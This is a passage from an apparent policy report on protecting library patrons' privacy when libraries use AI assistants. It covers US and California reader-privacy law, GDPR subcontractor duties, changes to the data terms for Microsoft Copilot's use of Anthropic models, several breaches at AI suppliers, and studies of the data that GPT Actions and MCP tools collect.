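In 2005 the FBI served a national security letter, which no judge had approved, on Library Connection, the consortium of Connecticut libraries whose policy on patron data appeared earlier. The FBI wanted to know who had used a particular library internet address during 45 minutes one February afternoon, and the consortium received the letter because it ran the network. The letter forbade the recipients to tell anyone about it. Four librarians who led Library Connection sued, and a federal judge found that the ban on speaking probably violated the First Amendment. In 2006 the government dropped first the ban and then the demand, so no court decided whether the FBI had been entitled to the records.

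Congress has since limited the use of these letters against libraries, but not against the communications companies that serve them. According to Enberg-Aravena, section 215 of the Patriot Act separately let a secret court order libraries to produce records, but that power lapsed in March 2020 except for earlier investigations and offenses.

Washington readers have less protection. The state's library provision, like those of Kansas and Nebraska, is an exemption from the public records law, which lets a library refuse a request from a member of the public. In *State v. Hilton* (2011), a Washington appeals court found that the provision created no privilege against judicial process, so it doesn't give a judge a reason to refuse a prosecutor's request.

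### California's Reader Privacy Act

California's *Reader Privacy Act* (2011), part of the state's Civil Code, established a rule much like Colorado's and applied it to private litigants as well. It took effect in January 2012. Its sponsor, state senator Leland Yee, said existing law was "completely inadequate" for book purchases, especially online and electronic ones (quoted in Price, *Roundup*).

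The act applies to a "provider", meaning a commercial entity that offers a book service to the public. A book service is one whose "primary purpose" is the rental, purchase, borrowing, browsing or viewing of books. The act doesn't cover a general store if books make up no more than 2 percent of its U.S. sales of consumer products. Magazines and newspapers don't count as books.

Forcing a provider to disclose a reader's information requires a court order. The judge must find a compelling interest in the information and no less intrusive way to get it, and the provider must have a chance to object first. Police must also show probable cause and notify the reader when they carry out the order, though a judge may delay the notice for up to 90 days. In a civil suit, the reader has at least 35 days before disclosure to ask the court to cancel the order, a period that the ChatGPT users whose conversations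 went into the Times sample did not have.

The act makes exceptions for a reader's consent to a specific disclosure, for emergencies that threaten life or serious injury, and for evidence of a crime against the provider or the reader. Police can also delay the deletion of a reader's records without a court order. If they ask, the provider must preserve the records for 90 days while they seek an order, and for another 90 days if they ask again.

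A provider that knowingly gives a reader's information to a government entity in violation of the act owes the reader up to $500 per violation, and government lawyers can sue for up to $500 more. The act states no penalty for giving the information to a private litigant. "Government entity" means a state or local agency, so the penalties don't apply to disclosures to the FBI. Providers must publish yearly counts of the demands they receive, but only if they have disclosed information about more than 30 users who are in California or whose location is unknown. No published decision appears to have imposed either penalty. As with the library statutes, this may be because providers obey the act or because readers never learn of violations.

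### Whether a book-recommending assistant qualifies

ChatGPT is almost certainly not a book service, because recommending books is not its primary purpose. An assistant built to help library patrons browse and borrow books comes much closer to meeting the definition. A judge might ask whether listing titles counts as "browsing" books or only as talking about them, but the assistant also places holds, which should qualify it under the "borrowing" part of the definition.

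Finding a provider is harder. A public library is not a commercial entity. The assistant's vendor is, but it offers its product to libraries, so a judge would have to accept that it also offers a book service to the public through them. The model provider, which received the preservation order in the Times case, offers text generation to the vendor and is the least likely of the three to qualify.

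An e-book vendor that ran its own assistant would fit the act best. OverDrive lends mainly books and deals directly with readers through Libby. Hoopla also lends films and music, so its primary purpose is debatable. If the act covers one of these companies, its definition of personal information is broad enough to include the patron's first question, because it covers anything that could be associated with her use of a book service.

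Even then, the act might not control a case like the Times's. Federal judges hearing federal claims generally apply federal evidence rules, and may weigh a state's privacy statute rather than treat it as a bar to disclosure.

### What a library can promise about deletion

OpenAI's terms had always allowed it to keep data under a court order. OpenAI promises to remove API logs after 30 days "unless we are legally required to retain them". According to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*, Stein pointed out that the user agreement allowed retention for legal process. A library that shortens such a clause to "deleted after 30 days" promises more than its supplier does.

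| Promise to patrons | When a library can make it |
|---|---|
| "We erase our copy of your chat when you close it." | If its logs and backups work that way and no records law or legal demand requires it to keep the chat |
| "The model provider erases your words within 30 days." | Only with the addition "unless the law requires it to keep them longer" |
| "The model provider does not store your words." | If zero data retention covers every feature the assistant uses, and the notice states the exceptions |
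| "We will tell you if anyone demands your records." | Only for demands the library itself receives, and only when the law lets it speak |
| "Nobody can ever obtain what you typed." | Never |

A library's freedom to delete its own copy of patron records depends on timing. Enberg-Aravena reports that Justice Department spokesman Mark Corallo said libraries would break no law by destroying the records before any subpoena arrived. Once a library receives a demand or can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it has to stop deleting relevant records. It therefore has to set up routine deletion beforehand, for every patron.

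Keeping the promise to tell patrons about a demand could also alert this patron's husband, because a library would probably send the notice by email and he reads hers. The assistant could ask her at sign-in how the library can safely reach her, but her answer would be another record to protect.

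## Contracts that bind the next subcontractor

A library can promise that a model provider will erase a patron's words only if the provider has a duty to erase them. But the library usually has a contract with the assistant's vendor, not with the provider, so it needs a flow-down clause, a contract term that obliges a vendor to impose the same duties on its own subcontractors. The vendor then writes the duty to erase into its contract with the provider, and the provider writes it into its contract with the cloud host. If one company leaves the duty out, no contract imposes it on the companies further along.

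European law requires such clauses, which the state library statutes described earlier mostly leave to negotiation. *Article 28* (2016) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets out the terms an organization must agree with the companies that handle personal data for it, and the terms those companies must agree with their own subcontractors. An American library can copy these terms into its contracts even where the GDPR does not apply.

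### The duties in Article 28

The GDPR calls an organization that decides why and how to use personal data a controller, and a company that handles the data on its behalf a processor. If the patron who wanted books on leaving her husband had used a library in Dublin, the library would be the controller and the assistant's vendor a processor. In *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, interprets the definition of a processor to include a processor's own processors. The model provider and the cloud host would normally be processors too, so Article 28 could govern a provider's log that the library never held. Michigan's and Connecticut's library laws may not cover that log.

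A processor may handle the data only on the controller's documented instructions. The library might instruct the vendor to use the patron's words to answer her and to place her hold. A model provider that also trained its own models on those words would exceed those instructions. A log for detecting misuse is harder to classify. The library could instruct the provider to keep one, or the provider could keep one for its own purposes and be responsible for it as a controller.

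The rule on instructions has an exception for processing that EU or national law requires. An American court order, such as the one that made OpenAI keep deleted conversations, falls outside that exception. A vendor may therefore want a wider exception in its contract, for anything required "by law or binding order of a governmental body". The EDPB does not consider this wording illegal in itself, but it does not accept it as an instruction from the controller or as an excuse for breaking the GDPR. For data that leaves Europe, it thinks the wording alone is unlikely to satisfy the GDPR. A provider could still face conflicting demands from an American court and a European regulator.

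Before a processor brings in another company, it needs the controller's "prior specific or general written authorisation". The difference between the two matters most when the controller does not reply. If the vendor needs specific authorization for a new model provider and the library misses the deadline, the vendor is not allowed to use that provider. Under a general authorization, the library approves a list of companies at the start, and the vendor must announce later changes early enough for the library to object. If the library overlooks the announcement, the change goes ahead. A vendor with hundreds of customers is unlikely to wait for each of them to reply, so it will probably offer only general authorization.

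The duties the vendor passes down must match its own in substance, though the wording may differ. If the library's contract requires the vendor and anyone working for it to erase a chat when the patron closes it, the vendor can't send that chat to a provider that keeps logs for 30 days. The vendor would have to arrange zero data retention with the provider or ask the library to accept looser terms.

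If the provider breaks its duties, the vendor remains fully liable to the library. The library has to show the regulator that it chose suitable companies throughout the chain. An American library has no such automatic claim against the vendor and has to write one into its contract.

Article 28 covers only companies that act on the controller's behalf, so it may not cover an e-book vendor. OverDrive, for example, decides for itself how long to keep lending history. A regulator might treat it as a second controller for some of that data, and the library's instructions would not bind OverDrive's handling of that portion. The EDPB's opinion does not address whether such a vendor is a controller, since the answer depends on what each company does.

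### How far down the chain the library must look

In July 2024, Denmark's regulator asked the EDPB whether a controller must identify every company in the chain or only its vendor's direct subcontractors. The EDPB answered in October that the controller must identify every company, however low the risk. The library should always have each company's name, address and contact person on hand, with a description of its work. The vendor should supply these details and keep them current without being asked.

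The EDPB gives practical reasons for this. People may ask a controller who has received their data. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that they are normally entitled to the recipients' actual names. If the patron has her question erased, the library must tell every company that received it, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The library also needs to reach a subcontractor quickly after a breach, or when a company in the middle of the chain has become insolvent and stopped answering.

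The library must verify that each of these companies offers "sufficient guarantees" that it will protect the data, and the amount of checking depends on the risk. A leaked question about leaving an abusive husband could put the patron in physical danger, so a library whose assistant receives such questions should check more thoroughly than a library whose assistant only announces opening hours. The library can send questionnaires, read outside auditors' reports or inspect a company's premises. It may rely on what the vendor reports about its subcontractors, but it should ask for more if the information is incomplete or raises doubts.

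The EDPB is less clear about whether the library has to read the contract between the vendor and the model provider. It sees no duty to ask for such contracts systematically, but it expects controllers to check samples and notes that they may be unable to judge a subcontractor's guarantees without reading the contract. A library with a single assistant has only a few contracts to sample, so it might as well ask for this one. Under the European Commission's standard clauses, the vendor has to provide a copy but may black out business secrets.

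Even an unredacted contract would show only what the provider has agreed to do. The EDPB states that clauses alone cannot demonstrate that the parties have put the guarantees into effect. A town library will not inspect a cloud host's data centre, so it will depend on questionnaires and on auditors paid by the vendor or provider.

### The American health-privacy rule

American law has a flow-down rule for medical information. Under the regulations that implement the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a company that handles patients' data for a hospital is a "business associate" and must have every subcontractor that receives the data agree to the same restrictions and conditions. Since 2013 these subcontractors have also counted as business associates, so the federal health department can penalize them directly, however many contracts separate them from the hospital.

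HIPAA gives the hospital less control than Article 28 gives a controller. The hospital needs assurances from its own business associate but not from the subcontractor, and the regulations do not require the hospital to approve the subcontractor or know its name. A hospital has to negotiate if it wants a list of the companies behind its assistant or a right to object to new ones.

The rule also depends on who receives the information. If the patron told a hospital's assistant about her husband, HIPAA would probably cover her words even after they reached the model provider. A public library is not a health care provider or an insurer, so HIPAA does not protect the same words typed into its chat window.

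### Permissions that flow down with the duties

A flow-down clause passes on whatever the first contract contains, including its loopholes. Suppose the library lets the vendor use chats for "improvement of services". The vendor can give the model provider the same permission, and the provider can argue that its models are among the services to improve. Patrons' questions would then go into training data without any company in the chain breaking its contract. The lawsuits over AI customer service showed that a vendor's freedom to use conversations for its own products can also affect whether a court treats it as an outsider.

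Narrower wording would allow each company to use a patron's words "only to answer that patron through the library's assistant". The vendor will object that it also needs those words to fix faults. The library can permit that use separately, with a time limit and a ban on training.

Vendors' own descriptions can also be broad. Microsoft states that outside AI companies may help it with troubleshooting and "support building product features", under commitments consistent with its data protection terms. Building features is a broader purpose than answering the customer, so a library should ask whether its patrons' conversations would be used for it, though Microsoft's terms may well limit the work to what a customer would accept.

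A promise about training also needs a close reading. Lamanna (2026), writing for Microsoft in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary*, says the company does not use customer data to train "generative AI foundation models". This rules out the use that most worries customers, but on its own it does not rule out training a smaller program, such as a filter for abusive messages.

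### Anthropic's models in Microsoft Copilot

Microsoft's Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software, shows how these terms work when a vendor adds a model provider to a product that customers already use. Copilot first ran on OpenAI's models, which Microsoft operated under its own data terms. On September 24, 2025, Microsoft added two of Anthropic's Claude models to Copilot Studio, a tool for building AI agents, and to Researcher, an agent that can read an organization's emails, chats, meetings and files (Microsoft, 2025).

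Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Use of Anthropic AI Models Creates Concerns for Tenants* (2025) quotes Microsoft's documentation at the time, under which its product terms and Data Processing Addendum "do not apply" to the use of Anthropic's models. In the addendum, Microsoft accepts the duties of a data processor. Microsoft's commitments on audits and on where data is kept did not apply either.

When an administrator turned on Claude, which was off by default, Anthropic's commercial terms and data processing addendum applied in place of Microsoft's. Office 365 IT Pros therefore went too far in concluding that "all bets are off". Customers gained a direct contract with the model provider, which a library rarely has, but they lost Microsoft's responsibility for the provider and compliance features such as Microsoft's audit records of each interaction.

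The arrangement changed within four months. According to Microsoft, a new switch for Anthropic's models appeared in administrators' settings on December 8, 2025, and Anthropic began serving customers as Microsoft's subprocessor on January 7, 2026. Microsoft's product terms and data protection addendum now applied to Claude. Jisc, the British education technology body, welcomed the change in *A welcome update on Microsoft Copilot and Anthropic* (2025) and noted that customers who had not fully evaluated the models could still opt out.

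Microsoft expected to finish the rollout by the end of February, but it says it removed the setting for using Anthropic as an "independent processor" only on May 1, 2026. Some customers may therefore have remained on Anthropic's terms until then.

| Date | Change | Data terms | How a customer could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 24, 2025 | Microsoft offers Claude in Researcher and Copilot Studio | Anthropic's | Do nothing |
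| January 7, 2026 | Anthropic becomes a subprocessor | Microsoft's | Turn Claude off; in the EU, the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) and the UK, do nothing |
| Mid-2026 | Microsoft offers Claude Fable 5 as a preview | Anthropic's | Do nothing |
| December 9, 2026 (planned) | Microsoft turns Claude on by default in the EU, EFTA and the UK, except for models that require data retention | Microsoft's | Turn Claude off |

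The January change enabled Anthropic by default for most customers outside Europe, so administrators who didn't want it had to switch it off. Under September's arrangement, it had stayed off unless they switched it on. European and British customers kept the older default because Claude ran outside the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to store and process European customers' data within the EU and EFTA.

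That default is about to change. On November 5, 2026, Lamanna promised that Microsoft would move Claude into the EU Data Boundary by the end of the year, and described the setting as off by default in the EU and EFTA. Nine days later, Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) reported that on December 9 Microsoft would turn Claude on there for every customer that had not chosen a setting. Lamanna's description was accurate at the time, but an administrator who relied on it and did nothing would end up with Claude on.

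British customers face the same deadline but don't get European processing. Constantin (2026) writes in *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* that Anthropic processes their data in the United States.

Microsoft's customers can have an administrator turn Claude off, before or after December 9, or limit it to chosen users. Many other vendors' customers can only object to a subcontractor or cancel the whole contract. But some features work only with Anthropic's models, so a customer that turns Claude off may lose part of the product. Microsoft is also removing the option to allow Claude in Word, Excel and similar programs but nowhere else in Copilot.

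Whoever administers the Microsoft account holds the veto. For a public library, that may be the city's technology office. If the library buys an assistant that a vendor built in Copilot Studio, the vendor may hold the veto, and the library needs a clause that forbids the vendor from changing model providers without the library's consent.

Bargaining power also affects the default settings a customer gets. According to Microsoft's documentation from the switch to subprocessor status, Claude was unavailable in its clouds for American government agencies because it lacked FedRAMP certification, a federal security approval for cloud services. The federal government had already set that condition for every supplier. A town library on the ordinary commercial service got Claude by default and had to find the setting to turn it off itself.

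### A newer model on different terms

Even after the January change, the subprocessor arrangement does not cover all of Anthropic's models. Microsoft says that customers who turn on Claude Fable 5 in Copilot accept Anthropic's commercial terms and data protection addendum, and that Anthropic controls how it stores their data. Topedia Blog quotes Microsoft's statement that the stored data are "not subject to your Microsoft Customer Agreement".

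Microsoft keeps Fable 5 off by default and warns that preview models are not for production use. According to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*, Microsoft also limited its own employees' use of Fable 5, at least for a time, because of Anthropic's retention rules. It seems that even one of Anthropic's largest business partners could not simply get an exemption. A library will have far less influence over a provider's retention period, though it can refuse to use the model.

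A familiar provider's role can also change. In June 2026, Microsoft added OpenAI as a subprocessor for some Copilot services, so that requests can go to computers that OpenAI operates, according to *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot’s Risk Profile* (Berry, 2026). Copilot had used OpenAI's models from the start, but by default on Microsoft's own computers. A library that asked only which company made the model would have received the same answer before and after the change, so it also has to ask who runs the computers that process its patrons' questions.

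Microsoft publishes a list of its subprocessors, and customers can subscribe to notices of changes. Whether this satisfies Article 28 depends on how it works in practice. The EDPB expects a processor to actively tell customers about changes. An email to subscribers does that, but a customer that never subscribed has to keep checking the list. A library's contract can require the vendor to notify a named person at least a set period before any patron's data goes to a new subprocessor.

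### The FTC's case against Ascension

The clearest American example of a regulator penalizing poor oversight of a subcontractor is the case of Ascension Data & Analytics, which served mortgage companies in its own corporate group. Ascension hired OpticsML to turn scanned mortgage documents into searchable text. OpticsML put the contents on a cloud server in plain text, where anyone on the internet could open them for a year. The files included tax information on about 60,000 customers, and people using Russian and Chinese network addresses accessed them, according to the National Law Review.

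These borrowers had dealt with a mortgage company, which used Ascension, which used OpticsML, so they were about as far from OpticsML as a library patron is from a model provider. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, brought its case against Ascension, although the exposed server belonged to OpticsML.

The FTC relied on the Safeguards Rule. As the FTC (2020) explained in announcing the settlement, the rule requires financial institutions to make sure that their vendors can protect customers' information and to bind them by contract to do so. The agency alleged that Ascension had failed to do this.

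Smith's remark was about financial companies. The Safeguards Rule does not apply to public libraries, and supplying a chatbot to one does not by itself bring a company under the rule. Ascension settled, so no court decided how much oversight the rule requires.

For an AI vendor outside finance, the FTC would have to use its general power over unfair and deceptive business practices. In a January 2024 statement, *AI Companies: Uphold Your Privacy and Confidentiality Commitments*, its staff warned that a company selling access to AI models may break the law if it promises not to use customers' data for training and then does so. A staff statement creates no new rule, and later commissioners can set other priorities. But the ban on deceptive practices is in a statute, and the FTC can enforce it without a contract with the company.

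A provider's public promises therefore have some value to a library that cannot negotiate. If a model provider advertises that it never trains on business customers' data and then trains on patrons' questions, the FTC could act even if the library has no claim of its own. The FTC would first have to discover the training, which would be harder than discovering OpticsML's open server.

According to DisputeSoft, the settlement required Ascension to set up a data security program and have it assessed at the start and every two years for ten years. A library can ask for regular assessments before anything goes wrong. It should also ask what happens between them, because a server could be left open for a year and closed again between two assessments made two years apart.

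## Two breaches at AI companies' suppliers and connected services

The loss from a breach at a supplier depends on what data the supplier held and what its credentials gave access to, because contracts do not bind intruders. In August 2025, an intruder used credentials held by Drift, an AI chatbot for companies' websites, to copy customer records from hundreds of organizations. In November, an intruder copied data about users of OpenAI's developer site from Mixpanel, which OpenAI used to measure use of the site. Drift seems to have had more access than its task required, and Mixpanel held names and email addresses that it did not need for measuring use.

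### Drift's access to support records

Cloudflare, an internet security company, put a chatbot called Drift on its website so that any visitor could get in touch. Salesloft, a sales-software firm, ran Drift on Amazon's cloud. Cloudflare had connected Drift to Salesforce, where it kept customer records and handled support requests. A customer who reported a fault dealt only with Cloudflare, but her message was stored in Salesforce, where Drift could access it.

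The connection relied on an OAuth token, a string of characters that lets one program use another service without a person's password. Drift stored these tokens for its customers, and each one gave Drift access that continued whether or not anyone was using the chatbot.

Salesloft reported on what is now Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* that the intruder had access to its account at GitHub, a service for storing code, from March to June 2025. The intruder then entered Drift's Amazon account, took the tokens and used them between August 8 and 18 to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) wrote for Google that the theft did not stem from a flaw in Salesforce's core platform, and judged that the intruder mainly wanted passwords and keys to other systems.

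Cloudflare (2025) reported that the intruder first logged in on August 12 and on August 17 copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. The text included customers' correspondence and contact details, such as email addresses and phone numbers, but the intruder did not get attachments. Some customers paste passwords or keys into support cases, although Cloudflare does not ask for them. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text, replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

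Cloudflare did not say how many of its customers were in the data. A Google analyst told The Record, a security news site, that Google knew of at least 700 victims. That figure appears to count organizations, so the number of people in their records must be far larger. Many of those people may never have opened a Drift chat window, since a support case was enough to put them in the data. A library assistant with a similar connection could expose information about patrons who have never used it.

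Salesloft at first said the incident had affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On August 28, Google reported that the intruder had also used tokens for another product, Drift Email, to read mail in a very small number of accounts. Elastic, a search-software company, had received no notice that it was affected, but it checked anyway and found one exposed mailbox (Elastic, 2025). Salesloft later told customers to treat every Drift connection and related data as potentially compromised.

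Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on August 20. Customers who had connected other services with their own keys had to cancel those keys themselves. Salesloft took Drift offline from September 5 to 16, then brought it back with shorter login sessions and narrower privileges. Cloudflare removed all Salesloft software and disconnected every outside service from Salesforce. It reconnected them one by one with new credentials, which it now replaces weekly.

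### What would have protected the support cases

The intruder could use Drift's token to list every type of record in Cloudflare's Salesforce account, count its customers and staff, and export all the support cases. Drift needed none of this access to pass on a visitor's message. A sales chatbot may have a good reason to check whether a visitor is already a customer, but it can do that without reading years of correspondence. If Cloudflare had limited Drift to creating new contacts and looking up contacts one at a time, the intruder could not have used the stolen token to open the cases. Cloudflare now advises companies to give each connected service only the access it needs.

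Salesforce could also have refused the intruder's logins if Cloudflare had restricted the connection to Drift's network addresses. According to Clari/Salesloft, genuine Drift traffic came only from a known set of addresses, and the logins Cloudflare recorded came from other addresses. This protection is weaker than limiting what the token could access, because the intruder had also entered Drift's Amazon account and might have been able to send requests from there.

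Cloudflare could also have kept less in the cases. After the theft, it wrote programs to search the stolen text for its tokens. Running similar programs on each case as it arrived could have removed many of the 104 tokens before August. A library can't rely on this method as much, because a sentence about a husband who reads his wife's email lacks the recognizable pattern of an access token. The library would do better to delete old conversations.

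Contract terms would have helped less. Salesloft hired outside investigators only in late August, five months after the intrusion began, so a promise of reasonable security would mainly have given customers a legal claim afterwards. Flow-down duties, which require a supplier to bind its subcontractors to the same terms, would also mainly provide a claim after a breach.

For a library, the most dangerous equivalent of Drift's token would be a single staff-level credential that lets the assistant's vendor open any account in the circulation system. A thief could use it to copy every patron's holds. OverDrive issues a separate token for each patron, so a thief could reach only the accounts whose tokens the vendor has stored, and the vendor can discard each token when the chat ends. Narrow permissions also limit what an assistant can pass on by mistake.

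Companies were still granting broad standing permissions the next year. In June 2026, an intruder used the connections of Klue, a market-research platform, to reach Salesforce data belonging to Klue's customers (Millward, 2026, *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*).

### OpenAI's analytics supplier

Developers who build on OpenAI's models manage their accounts at platform.openai.com. If a library's vendor uses those models, its engineers probably sign in there. OpenAI sent data about these visits to Mixpanel to learn how people used the site and to improve it. Sending this data played no part in answering developers' requests.

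According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the stolen dataset could include a user's name, email address, approximate location, browser, operating system, referring websites, and user or organization ID. It held no prompts, answers, passwords or access keys. OpenAI did not give the number of people affected, and Mixpanel's *Our response to a recent security incident* (2025) mentions only a "limited number" of its customers.

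Mixpanel says it detected a campaign of fraudulent text messages on November 8, and OpenAI says Mixpanel learned on November 9 that an intruder had exported data. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, though neither company gives the date, and handed over the affected dataset on November 25. OpenAI published a notice the next day and began contacting users. Mixpanel made its own disclosure on November 27, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI User Data Exposed in Mixpanel Hack*.

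OpenAI's notice originally described the people affected as users of its programming interface. On December 19, OpenAI added that some ChatGPT users were also in the data because they had submitted help requests or logged in to the developer site. OpenAI says it had notified these people at the same time as everyone else. But for more than three weeks, someone who used only ChatGPT could have read the public notice and wrongly concluded that it did not concern them.

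OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and said it would raise its security requirements for all suppliers. Mixpanel reset every employee's password and ended the active sessions on affected accounts.

OpenAI could have made the loss much smaller by sending less data. The dataset already contained user IDs, which are enough to tell one returning visitor from another. If a product manager needed to know who a visitor was, OpenAI could have looked up the ID in its own records. Without names and email addresses, the thief could still have linked each person's visits, but matching an ID to a name would have required access to those records. The data would then have been of little use for the fraudulent messages that OpenAI warned users to expect.

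A contract could have required Mixpanel to delete old records quickly, which would have left fewer people in the dataset. It could also have prohibited identifying details, but OpenAI could have left those out without Mixpanel's agreement. Zero data retention would have made no difference, because the thief took no prompts or answers.

The theft didn't expose what any library patron had asked, but it put patrons at indirect risk because the thief might have sent a vendor's engineer a convincing message and obtained the key to the vendor's OpenAI account. Similar data about a library's own visitors would reveal more. If the library's analytics supplier received a patron's name and email address along with the web page for a book on leaving an abusive husband, anyone who stole that data would learn what she had been looking for without seeing her chat.

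### Chats that a supplier had agreed not to keep

A 2026 breach exposed the text of AI conversations. Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, hired Fireworks AI to run some of the models behind its AI assistant. Fireworks also sorted users' chats into categories for Insights, a Notion feature that shows organizations how their staff use AI. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) states that the stolen data included chat transcripts used for Insights, from fewer than 1 percent of its customers' workspaces.

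Fireworks was not supposed to have those transcripts, because it had agreed by contract to keep no data, according to Notion's help page as quoted in KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026). During its investigation, Notion learned that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used". In its general privacy information, Notion had told business customers that most of its models came with zero data retention. It had also told customers that its ban on training applied to every provider in the chain. That ban may well have held, even though Fireworks retained data.

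The breach is a reason not to treat a zero-retention clause as proof that no copy exists. A library could ask its vendor for evidence that an independent auditor had run test conversations through the provider's system and then searched its storage for them. The evidence would cover only the features the auditor tested. Notion used Fireworks both to answer users and to sort their chats, and a test of the first task might have missed the second.

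Notion could also have avoided sending chats to Fireworks for Insights. The sorting helped organizations study their use of AI, but users didn't need it to get an answer. A library that wants to know which subjects patrons ask about could count them on its own server without sending anything to a second company.

Leaving identifying information out of the transcripts was one precaution that worked. Most had no label naming their author or workspace, and none contained the results of tool calls. In a library, those results could include the email address in OverDrive's reply to a hold request. However, the text of a transcript can still identify someone, as with the redacted ChatGPT logs.

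Fireworks suffered two breaches in October 2026, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). In the later one, the intruder got in through a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' development machines and obtained customers' datasets. A contract can forbid a provider to put users' conversations on development machines, where engineers often work with looser controls.

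Other customers had given Fireworks standing permissions. According to Uber's statement, as reported in *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), Uber built a cloud environment for Fireworks, and an intruder used Fireworks's valid credentials to read driver's license data there without triggering Uber's alerts.

### Permission from an employee

Vercel, which hosts websites, lost data in 2026 through an AI tool that it had never bought. At least one Vercel employee had signed up for Context AI's consumer office assistant with a work Google account and granted it "Allow All" permissions, according to Context AI's *Security Update* (2026). An intruder at Context AI stole the token that gave the assistant this access. Vercel (2026) reports that the intruder used it to take over the employee's Google account and then reached Vercel's systems, where customers' stored settings included passwords and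 keys.

Context AI detected the breach in March and told one customer it had identified as affected. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken consumer users' tokens. Vercel had no contract with Context AI, so no flow-down clause or notice period could have applied.

Vercel could have prevented the loss with an administrator setting that blocks outside applications until someone at the company approves them. A library faces the same risk if a librarian connects her work mailbox, which may contain patrons' questions, to an AI tool for drafting slides.

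### When users found out

People can't protect themselves from the effects of a theft until someone tells them about it, and in a chain of companies, each one may wait to hear from the one before it.

| Supplier and customer | When the intruder took the data | When the supplier told its customer | When the customer told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift and Cloudflare | August 12–17, 2025 | August 23 | September 2 |
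| Mixpanel and OpenAI | By November 9, 2025 | An early notice on an unstated date; the dataset on November 25 | From November 26 |
| Fireworks and Notion | October 2026 | November 2, test data only; November 6, possibly customer data | November 9 |

Cloudflare took ten days to notify its customers, partly because it first searched the stolen text for each customer's data. Salesloft had posted a public notice on August 20, but Cloudflare says it had no indication then that the notice concerned its data. OpenAI and Notion each began telling people the day after their supplier delivered the full dataset, so most of their delay was spent waiting for the supplier.

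The first warning can also be incomplete. On November 2, Fireworks told Notion about a small set of stolen data, which turned out to be artificial test material. Notion disconnected Fireworks the next morning anyway and deleted its data from Fireworks a day later. Both steps were sensible, but neither could recover the data the intruder already had.

Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a processor must tell the controller about a breach "without undue delay", and the controller normally has 72 hours from learning of it to tell the regulator. If an American library's contracts gave each company 72 hours to warn the next, news of a breach at the cloud host could take nine days to reach the library through the model provider and the assistant's vendor. Requiring every subcontractor to notify the library directly when it notifies its own customer would cut this to three days. The clause should require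 a first notice even when the facts are incomplete, and a copy of the affected data as soon as the subcontractor has it.

A library may have the data and still not know whom to warn. Notion returned the unlabeled transcripts to the right workspaces, presumably by comparing them with its own copies. A library that erases each chat when the patron closes it would have no copies to compare, and might have to post a general notice on its website. A public notice would be safer than a personal one for the patron whose husband reads her email.

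## Experiments on what agents and tools pass on

An intruder at a supplier can steal only what the supplier has received. How much an outside tool receives depends on the information it requests and on what the model includes in each call. Researchers have studied these requests by collecting the tools' published descriptions. To study the calls, they give AI agents private details that the task does not require.

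### What tools ask for

In 2024, users could build and share their own versions of ChatGPT, called custom GPTs, and attach Actions, which sent data to outside services much as MCP tools do now. In *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*, Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2024) examined 119,274 GPTs and 4,592 Actions collected that May.

Every Action has a specification that describes in ordinary language each piece of data it accepts. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort these descriptions into 145 types of data in 24 categories, such as location, health and personal information. People checked about 2,000 of the results and found the type correct in about 92 percent. The method identifies the data an Action was built to receive, but not what any user's conversation sent to it.

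About half of the Actions requested at least five items of data, and a fifth requested at least ten. Among GPTs with Actions, 6.5 percent collected email addresses and 9.1 percent collected passwords, access keys or other credentials, although OpenAI prohibited this. Only 0.3 percent had an Action that explicitly requested health information, but 46.5 percent had one that accepted a search query, which can contain any information a user enters.

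The researchers tried a recipe GPT called Healthy Chef. The Action that looked up recipes received the user's ingredients and dietary preferences. A second Action, from the advertising company Adzedek, received the user's entire question, including health details. Loosely defined text fields, like a library catalogue's search box, make it easy to pass on this much. *ArguShield* (2026) cites Shayesteh and Wilson, who found at least one field such as "query", "notes" or "context" in 36.9 percent of 2,344 specifications for GPTs.

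Wu and colleagues also compared what each Action collected with its privacy policy. For most types of data, the policy did not mention the collection. Only 5.8 percent of Actions had a policy that covered everything they collected. The paper's summary describes these policies as clear, but the count includes vague statements, so fewer Actions had fully clear ones. However, about 13 percent of the mismatches that the comparison software reported in a test were false, and such errors make policies look less complete than they are. Among Actions whose policy text appeared at least four times in the collection, 27 percent had an empty policy and 5 percent linked to OpenAI's policy.

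### MCP servers in 2026

MCP now has far more tools than GPTs had Actions. *Ads for Agents* (2026), a study of MCP servers that deliver advertising, contacted every server it could find on November 12, 2026, and counted 98,542 that offered a total of almost 1.2 million tools. The researchers called only tools they could test without private data, so the study is better evidence of scale than of what happens to a user's words.

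*What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) analyzed the code of 10,655 MCP servers to trace whether private data read by a program could leave that program. It found privacy-related data in 62.5 percent of the servers and a risk of leaks in 12.4 percent. The paper emphasizes that categories such as developer tools contain many risky servers, but this is mainly because those categories are large. In one marketplace, 260 of 2,153 developer tools (12 percent) had a leak risk, about the same as the overall rate, so a library can't judge a server by its category.

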